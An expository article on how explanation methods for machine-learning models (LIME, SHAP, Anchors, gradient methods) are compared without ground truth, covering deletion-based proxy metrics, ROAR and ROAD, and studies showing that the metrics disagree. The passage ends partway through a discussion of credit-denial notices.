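# Comparing explanation methods without ground truth: theory on simple models and experiments on proxy metrics

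## Why explanations of a model are hard to check

Machine-learning models learn from examples to turn an input, such as a patient's measurements or the text of a review, into a prediction. The most accurate ones (deep neural networks, ensembles of several hundred decision trees) make so many small calculations that even their builders cannot say in plain words why a model predicted diabetes for one patient and not another. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain these predictions. Most of its methods are *explainers*, which take a trained model and one input and return an explanation of the model's prediction for that input. Explainers often contradict each other, and for a complex model nobody has the *ground truth*, an explanation known to be correct, to check them against.

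A single medical prediction shows how far the contradictions can go. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, took a neural network that predicts diabetes, picked one patient whom the network classified as diabetic, and ran four explainers on that prediction. Each of the four returns a *feature attribution*: a number for each input feature that expresses its importance to the prediction. Here a positive number means that the feature pushed the network towards "diabetic", a negative one that it pushed the other way. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, print the same comparison and single out these features:

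| Explainer | Towards "diabetic" | Away from "diabetic" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Diabetes pedigree function | |
| SHAP | Glucose | Body-mass index |
| LIME | Glucose, body-mass index | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose, body-mass index | Blood pressure |

The gradients explainer measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly, and integrated gradients add up these rates along a path from a reference input to the real one. The diabetes pedigree function is a score for family history. A doctor would conclude from the SHAP output that this patient's body-mass index counted against the diagnosis, and from the LIME output that it counted in favour. The doctor can't infer that at least one of the two is wrong without knowing what each number measures.

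### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. A model that is very complicated as a whole may still be almost linear close to one input, and LIME fits a linear approximation there.

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, delete some of its words; for an image, grey out some patches.
2. Query the model on each copy and record the output.
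3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, limited to a handful of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model $g$ that makes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

as small as possible. Here $f$ is the model under study, $x$ the input, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ a string of ones and zeros that records which pieces of the input survived in that copy. $D$ is a distance. The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ decides how quickly a copy loses weight as it moves away from $x$, so a small bandwidth makes LIME attend only to near-copies.

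Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the explanation to be locally faithful. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input, whether or not the model is right. They concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$.

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. Write $v(S)$ for the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$, and $F$ for the set of all features. Feature $i$ then receives

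$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula averages the change in the model's expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. For example, consider a diabetes model that uses only glucose and body-mass index. Its expected output is 0.30 with neither known, 0.50 with only glucose known, 0.40 with only body-mass index known, and 0.90 with both known. Glucose contributes $0.50-0.30=0.20$ if it is revealed first and $0.90-0.40=0.50$ if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Body-mass index contributes $0.40-0.30=0.10$ if it is revealed first and $0.90-0.50=0.40$ if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, which is the difference between the expected output with both features known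 and with neither known.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for Shapley values, but the proof assumes that a method for removing features has already been chosen, and most models cannot accept an input with missing values. One can retrain the model without the feature, average over the values it takes alongside the known features, average over all its values as if features were independent, or replace it with its mean. These choices can give different $v(S)$ and hence different Shapley values for the same prediction.

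The two methods are also more closely related than they appear in the diabetes table. LIME's regression does not return Shapley values with its own distance-based weights, but Lundberg and Lee show that it does if one replaces them with a particular set of weights derived from the theory.

A *rule explanation* instead gives conditions under which the model makes a particular prediction. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed an explainer that finds such rules. In *Anchors* (2018), they gave it its current name and most of its current method. A rule that Anchors returns is called an *anchor*. For example, if a model classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". When those two words are kept and the others are replaced with similar words, the prediction almost always stays positive.

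Two quantities govern the search. The *precision* of a rule $A$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the rule's conditions are kept and the rest of the input is perturbed:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid A)$ generates perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, which Anchors measures on perturbed inputs drawn without the condition. High precision alone is trivial to get, since a rule that spells out every detail of $x$ fits only $x$ and is never wrong. Anchors therefore demands a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, prefers wide coverage. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries out each possible extra condition. From samples it estimates the precision of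 every candidate, then extends the best ones further until some pass the threshold. Because the precision is an estimate, the guarantee is that a returned rule clears 0.95 with high probability. Each added condition can only shrink the coverage, so short rules tend to be the widely applicable ones, and the 2016 version asked directly for the shortest.

Some predictions have no short anchor. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 0.57 probability of having a salary above $50,000, close to the point where the prediction flips. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country, so although the rule is correct, it applies to hardly anyone else.

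The advantage of a rule is its clear boundary. An anchor, for example, applies only to inputs that meet its conditions. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in one review, but its output doesn't show that the same word has no such positive effect in another.

### Why nobody has the ground truth

Anyone with a neural network's file can print every parameter. The printout would describe the model completely, but no human could use it. Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An explainer has to describe a complex model with something simpler, which leaves part of the model out, and more than one choice of what to leave out is defensible.

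The model's predictions on real data do not determine the explanation either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on every item in the data but produces arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

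Comparing explanations with human annotations does not test whether they are faithful to the model. Some large image collections include annotators' outlines of the object or marks showing what they looked at, and an explainer can score well by highlighting the same region. But these annotations record what people found relevant, which may differ from what the model used. The best-known example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow would score badly against an outline of the animal, although it correctly exposes a bad classifier. Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish an explanation's correctness, meaning its faithfulness to the model, from its plausibility to people, and insist on testing each separately.

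Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar case with text. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. Using "Posting" would still have helped the classifier, because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A reader who rejected the explanation because it made no sense could therefore have been wrong. An absurd explanation can come from a broken explainer or a broken model, and a reader can't tell which by inspection alone. Readers can also be misled by an explanation that looks sensible. Nauta and colleagues recount work by Adebayo and colleagues in which heatmaps meant to explain an image classifier closely resembled the output of an edge detector,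 which doesn't use the classifier at all. Viewers could easily have mistaken the highlighted outlines for the reasons behind the classifier's predictions.

The deepest difficulty is that "important" has several meanings, even when the model is perfectly transparent. Consider a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ in which body-mass index has the weight 0.02, and a patient whose index is 27 where the average is 32. The gradient for body-mass index is $+0.02$, so a higher index would raise the score. If the features are independent, the Shapley value is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, as Lundberg and Lee show. Here it is $0.02\times(27-32)=-0.10$, so this patient's index lowered the score compared with an average patient's. Both numbers are right, although their signs are opposite. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, make the same distinction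 when they compare LIME with SHAP on tabular data. Because a LIME coefficient in that setting is a slope rather than a contribution, they multiply it by the feature's distance from its mean before comparing it with a Shapley value.

Something like this may explain the disagreement over body-mass index in the diabetes case. But a neural network is not linear, and Rawal and colleagues suspect a further cause. LIME and SHAP query the model on synthetic inputs, many of which resemble no real patient, and the network may respond erratically to those.

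They also give a formula that puts several of these meanings side by side. Let an explainer choose the attribution $I$ that minimises

$$\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}_x}\ell\bigl(f(n),\;f(x)+I\cdot(n-x)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_x$ is a set of synthetic neighbours of $x$ and $\ell$ is the squared error. If random Gaussian noise generates the neighbours, the answer is LIME's. If the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient. If the neighbours are instead the corners of a box, where each feature takes either its real value or the average one, then with suitable weights it is SHAP's. The explainers differ in the neighbourhood over which they approximate the model, and nothing in the model says which neighbourhood a user ought to care about. Anchors answers yet another question, namely which features are enough to hold the prediction in place.

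### Why experiments dominate

Without ground truth, researchers mostly use a *proxy metric*, a measurable score that stands in for an explanation's correctness. A common one measures how much the prediction changes when researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest. Such a score needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including the large ones that people actually want explained. It also lets researchers rank explainers, which they need to do when they present a new method. And it requires no proofs, which would be very hard to obtain for a deep network.

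Proxy metrics also cost far less than experiments with people. A small change of settings can produce thousands of different explanations, more than any panel of volunteers could assess. Nauta and colleagues also report a more principled objection to user studies, which is that participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations. This penalises a method that accurately describes a strange model.

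In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 26 students predicted a model's behaviour on unseen cases and could answer "I don't know". In one task, where the model answered questions about an image, the students' predictions were right 61.5% of the time without any explanation, 57.5% with one from LIME and 93.0% with one anchor. These results are good evidence about which format people apply correctly, but weaker evidence about which method describes the model more accurately, because a faithful explanation can still mislead readers who apply it to cases it doesn't cover.

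Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that look reasonable. Another measure, quantitative evaluation, appeared in 58%. User studies appeared in 22%, but only 23% of those involved domain experts, so about 5% of the 312 papers had a user study with experts. (Rawal and colleagues cite this survey but give the share with user studies as one in seven rather than about one in five.) The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

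The 58% is only limited reassurance, because most papers that measured anything measured just one or two properties. Those that measured one often chose plausibility. In their wider catalogue of tests, Nauta and colleagues list about sixty papers that compared explanations with expectations from domain knowledge, 31 that deleted or added features step by step, and seven that checked explanations against the workings of a model that can be read directly.

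In more recent work, Selbæk and Hammer still describe how to tell a good explanation from a bad one as an unsettled question, and they note that several widely used fidelity metrics fail to rank explanations reliably even on transparent models. They also damaged explanations on purpose and tested whether six metrics gave the damaged versions worse scores. Metrics that reward an explanation for being simple or concentrated on few features gave the damaged version a better score than the intact one.

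The alternative is to begin with a model whose workings one can read, such as a linear model, a small decision tree or an if-then rule, derive mathematically what the explainer returns on it, and compare that with what it should return. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compare LIME and Anchors on classifiers of this sort in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, where they note the lack of adequate quality metrics. For a linear model, the expression $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ is a *closed form*, an explicit formula for the explainer's output, obtained by proof rather than by running the explainer. If the model ignores a feature, then $w_j=0$ and the attribution is exactly zero for every possible input, whereas an experiment could only show that it was close to zero on the inputs tried. This approach has two limitations. A linear model can be understood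 without an explainer, and the comparison requires agreement on what the explainer should return. That agreement is easy for a feature the model ignores, but for one it uses, $w_j$ and $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ are both reasonable answers.

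## Proxy scores: deleting features and watching the prediction

Most proxy metrics are based on the assumption that if an explanation identifies the features a prediction depends on, removing those features should change the prediction. The standard experiment has five steps.

1. Run an explainer on an input and rank the features by their attributions.
2. Remove the top-ranked features, or disturb them with random noise.
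3. Query the model on the altered input and record how much its output changes.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and average the changes.
5. Do the same for the other explainers, removing the same number of features each time. The explainer with the largest average change gets the best score.

Researchers can delete a word from a text, but an image model needs a value for every pixel, so they replace the removed pixels with an average colour, black, a blur or noise. They also have to decide how many features to remove. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight of the resulting scores into one notation and describes how the early ones worked. Samek and colleagues divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, overwrote the squares with random pixels, starting with the most relevant square, and averaged the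 drop in the model's score over all the steps. Petsiuk and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a blurred image, restoring the pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the model's score recovered.

### Five common scores

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation selects. For a feature attribution, $R$ is usually $S_k$, the $k$ features with the highest attributions. The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else.

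DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

*Comprehensiveness* (COMP) is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the selected words. *Sufficiency* (SUFF) is the drop after keeping only those words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Suppose a model gives the review "This movie is not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.40 without the words "not bad" and 0.85 with only those two words. Selecting "not bad" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.05. For a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard".

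Both scores ignore how large an attribution is once it has put the features in order. *Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the sizes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of attributions and $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input. The attributions predict that the output will fall by $\phi^{\top}I$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. For example, an attribution of 0.02 for body-mass index predicts that lowering the index by 5 lowers the output by 0.10. If the output falls by 0.16 instead, the squared error is 0.0036.

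For tabular data, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, released an open-source benchmark with six explainers, a random baseline and seven real datasets from areas such as lending and healthcare. It includes the *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) and the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU):

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(\cdot\mid x,\,S_k)}\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(\cdot\mid x,\,\overline{S_k})}\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|.$$

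The distribution $q(\cdot\mid x,S)$ adds Gaussian noise to the numerical features in $S$ and leaves the others unchanged. $\overline{S_k}$ is the set of features outside the top $k$. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark reports the area under each curve as $k$ varies, which avoids choosing a single $k$.

### One model, opposite rankings

These scores can contradict each other even on a tiny model whose every output is known. Let a model use three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let its score depend on which of them are present:

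| Features present | $a,b,c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,c$ | $b,c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

One explanation selects $a$ and another selects $b$. Sufficiency is $1-0.5=0.5$ for $a$ and $1-0.2=0.8$ for $b$. Lower sufficiency is better, so $a$ ranks first. Comprehensiveness is $1-0.8=0.2$ for $a$, because $b$ and $c$ remain, and $1-0.5=0.5$ for $b$. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so $b$ ranks first.

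Both calculations are correct. Feature $a$ affects the score most on its own, but removing it changes the score little when $b$ and $c are both present. Feature $b$ has little effect alone but a large one when combined with other features. Shapley values don't settle which feature matters most either. If the model's score is 0 with no features present, $a$ and $b$ tie at 0.4 and $c$ gets 0.2.

The attributions with the lowest infidelity can rank either $a$ or $b$ first, depending on the perturbations. We encode "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. If each perturbation removes one feature, the prediction drops by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the attributions $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ have zero infidelity and rank $b$ first. If each perturbation removes two features, zero infidelity requires $\phi_b+\phi_c=0.5$, $\phi_a+\phi_c=0.8$ and $\phi_a+\phi_b=1$. The solution is $(0.65, 0.35, 0.15)$,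 which ranks $a$ first.

### Deletion creates inputs unlike the training data

A model learns from complete photographs and sentences. When researchers grey out a third of a photograph, the output may change because the model has lost an important feature, or because it wasn't trained on photographs with grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the second cause can matter. They started with an image classifier that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because the altered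 photographs were unlike its training data.

Adding noise has the same problem as deleting features. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts 1 if the first of two features is above zero and ignores the second. The input is the point $(2,2)$. An explanation that ranks the first feature higher is right, but PGI can only favor it if the noise pushes the first feature below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that happens about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero whichever feature the explanation ranks higher. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the noisy points then lie where there is no real data. Choosing a suitable standard deviation in advance requires some idea of the right explanation.

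On text, someone can deliberately exploit the fact that inputs with deleted words look unusual. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that raises comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations. It detects whether the model has received a complete document or one with words missing, so the model can behave differently on the inputs that only the benchmark uses. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the algorithm raised the combined score of randomly selected words from −0.16 to 0.50, where higher is better. LIME scored 0.01 without the algorithm. The model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

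Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of strange inputs with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explainer, they removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and measured its accuracy. They took a larger fall in accuracy to mean a better explainer. They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features, or 75% of the total.

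Several popular explainers did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three collections of photographs, at every level of removal. These were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both run an explainer on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions.

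ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers on three image collections at several levels of removal, which required 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, because of the computation required.

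Retraining also changes what the experiment measures, since the new network is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. But a pixel can be informative about the label even if the original network never used it, and an explainer can improve its ROAR score by ranking such pixels highly.

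In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) use a counterexample to prove this weakness. Each input has two binary features, and the label always equals the first. One attribution marks either the first or the second feature, depending on the model, so it carries information about the model. ROAR removes the marked feature, and when that is the second, the label can still be predicted from the first. Another attribution always marks the first feature, so it carries no information about the model. It still gets a better ROAR score, because removing the first feature always removes the information about the label.

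They then showed that something similar happens with real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, because the blur doesn't use the model. But Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter improved it in 74. The likely reason is that smoothing groups the removed pixels into larger patches. On a collection of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. When the removed pixels are scattered, their remaining neighbours show nearly the same thing, but a rectangle can remove a whole wing.

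This casts doubt on Hooker and colleagues' ranking. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the weaker methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of the first two methods' advantage may therefore have come from removing compact shapes rather than from explaining the network better. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods of this kind improve an explainer and found no substantial gain in faithfulness.

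Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area leaks information. Removing exactly the bird from every photograph leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a retrained network can still learn to recognise birds. Their successor to ROAR, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the hole with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which makes its outline harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining and uses up to 99% less computation. But smooth maps still tend to get better scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

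These approaches only partly answer the objection. Deleting features without retraining tests the right model on strange inputs, while retraining makes the inputs familiar but produces a different model. More natural replacements for the missing pixels reduce the problem but don't show how much of a score comes from the shape of the removed area.

### Each score has an explainer that optimises it

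A second objection is that someone who knows a score's formula can usually construct the explainer that does best on it. This objection would hold even if deletion did nothing except remove information.

Infidelity makes this especially clear. It is an average squared error, so minimising it is a least-squares regression. If the perturbations vary enough to determine a unique solution, the best attributions are

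$$\phi^{*}=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(s(x)-s(x-I))\bigr].$$

Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar explainers are solutions of this problem for different perturbations:

| Perturbation | Explainer with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| Setting one feature to zero | Occlusion (the drop in output when that feature goes) |
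| Setting random groups of features to zero, with suitable probabilities | Shapley values |

For the first row, suppose the perturbation changes only feature $i$, by a small amount $\epsilon$. The error is zero when $\phi_i\epsilon=s(x)-s(x-\epsilon e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero gives the derivative. In the other two rows, multiplying the optimal attribution by the feature's value gives the occlusion score or the Shapley value.

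Rawal and colleagues generalise the point. Their formula for the error of a linear approximation yields LIME, SHAP or the gradient, depending on the choice of synthetic neighbours. If a researcher also uses the formula to score explanations, the explainer that uses the same neighbours as the score gets the best score by definition.

They extend the charge to PGI, which they describe as interchangeable with LIME's objective apart from using absolute instead of squared errors. That goes a little too far. PGI uses only the ranking of the features and never checks an attribution's size, so it doesn't measure the error of a linear approximation at all. But the bias they suspect does exist when the noise is small. If the model is smooth near $x$, with partial derivatives $g_i$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

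$$\mathrm{PGI}_k\approx\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S_k}g_i^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The $k$ features with the steepest gradients make this as large as possible, for any model and any $k$. An explainer that ranks features by the size of their gradients will therefore do at least as well as SHAP on this score, even when the user wants to know how a patient differs from the average. Rawal and colleagues also found in experiments that PGI and PGU gave misleading results in half of the tests on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP.

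Yeh and colleagues knew about the link between scores and explainers and regarded it as a strength. They say infidelity lets a researcher first decide which perturbations matter and then derive the best explainer for them. For images, they argue that removing random pixels is fairly meaningless because the surrounding pixels supply what is missing, so they remove square patches and derive a new explainer from that choice. This defence is reasonable if there is a reason, independent of the score, to care about the chosen perturbations. Without one, the fact that an explainer scores best means very little. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if a patient's glucose fell slightly has such a reason to use small perturbations, and in that case it is right that gradients score best.

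A more modest defence of these scores is that practical explainers only approximate the optimum. LIME with too few samples can do badly on the objective it is meant to minimise, and a score that exposes this is useful for checking one explainer under different settings. It is much less useful for choosing between LIME and SHAP. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and they give researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting their own. Reporting the assumptions behind scores would also help, since a reader who knows the perturbations can often work out which explainer they favour.

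### Randomising the model's weights

An older test, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, doesn't delete features. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and runs the explainer again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't reflect much of what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this test, while plain gradients passed.

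The test was influential because it takes little compute and needs no ground truth. It can expose an explainer that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence that an explainer is faithful, since one that returned fresh random noise every time would pass easily. The test also can't rank the explainers that pass. Failing it is weaker evidence against an explainer than it first appeared. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) points out that when only the layers near the output are randomized, strong signals from the earlier layers still tend to dominate the result, so even a faithful explanation may keep much of its shape.

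### How far the scores agree

The contradictions above would matter less if the scores usually agreed in practice. Klein and colleagues tested whether they do, using LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explainers and 20 metrics. They used photographs, medical and other volumetric data, and three-dimensional point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each. They computed 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, including infidelity, ROAD, a version of sufficiency and several forms of deletion.

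Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks each explainer received from different faithfulness metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44% of the tests, compared with the 10% expected by chance at the threshold used. The metrics therefore agree to some extent, but poorly for eleven measures of supposedly the same property. The test compares only eleven ranks at a time and will miss some real agreement, so the other 56% shouldn't be read as pure noise. The disagreement was about equally large for every dataset and architecture, but it varied greatly between explainers. The ranks for expected gradients, a relative of SHAP, varied significantly less than random ones in every test, while those for occlusion never did.

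Some of the individual ranks on images are hard to reconcile:

| Explainer | Best rank (of 17) | Worst rank (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP attention, a method for transformer networks | 1st on pixel flipping, a deletion test | 17th on sufficiency |
| Guided backpropagation | 1st on faithfulness correlation | 17th on ROAD |
| LIME | 9th on sufficiency | 17th on five metrics |

*Faithfulness correlation* is the correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of features and the drop in output when those groups are removed. A researcher who wanted to promote guided backpropagation could report only this metric without saying anything false. Rankings also depend on the type of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of 17 explainers on images and the best of 14 on point clouds.

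Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and its spread. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) similarly proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates explainers across multiple settings. These approaches protect against selective reporting, but they don't make the average meaningful if the metrics measure different things. Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee a meaningful average either. LATEC's three metrics of heatmap simplicity agreed in every test on images, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because all three treat each pixel separately, and so rate a compact highlighted region as more complex than a few scattered dots.

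### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues prove that noisy measurement is not the only cause of the disagreement. They construct a model that takes four binary features and outputs a score from 0 to 20, then compare three attributions for the input in which all four features are present. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each attribution, and infidelity removes one feature at a time.

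| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score ranks a different attribution first, and for any two of the scores there is a pair of attributions that they rank in opposite orders. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's output by 12, so infidelity favors an attribution of 12 for it. But features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1, while features 3 and 4 produce 6. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen on real models. LATEC is better evidence for that.

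To locate the source of the conflict, Shanklin and colleagues write the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ in a general form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr].$$

The formula contains three choices. The distribution $\nu$ determines the *comparisons*, which are the altered inputs given to the model. The *assessment* $\ell$ determines which responses count in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness and Samek's score, for example, use the same assessment but different comparisons, since comprehensiveness removes a single set of features and Samek's score removes many sets in turn. PGI differs from Samek's score in its assessment, because it rewards any change in the model's confidence, while Samek's score rewards a fall and penalises a rise. Faithfulness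 correlation and infidelity differ in aggregation. The former uses a correlation and the latter a mean, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't affect faithfulness correlation but can make the infidelity score much worse. ROAR doesn't fit the formula because it alters the model as well as the input.

In their interpretation, "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of important words could mean either that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. On this view no score is best, and users have to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, drew the gloomier conclusion that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

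Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting has to justify the choice of claim, so that makers of explainers can't just pick whichever claim suits their method. They apply this to credit denials. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan has to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Nair and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in the model's score among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

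Two considerations favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice should explain why this application failed, and one of the regulator's example methods compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, although the example Nair and colleagues give uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

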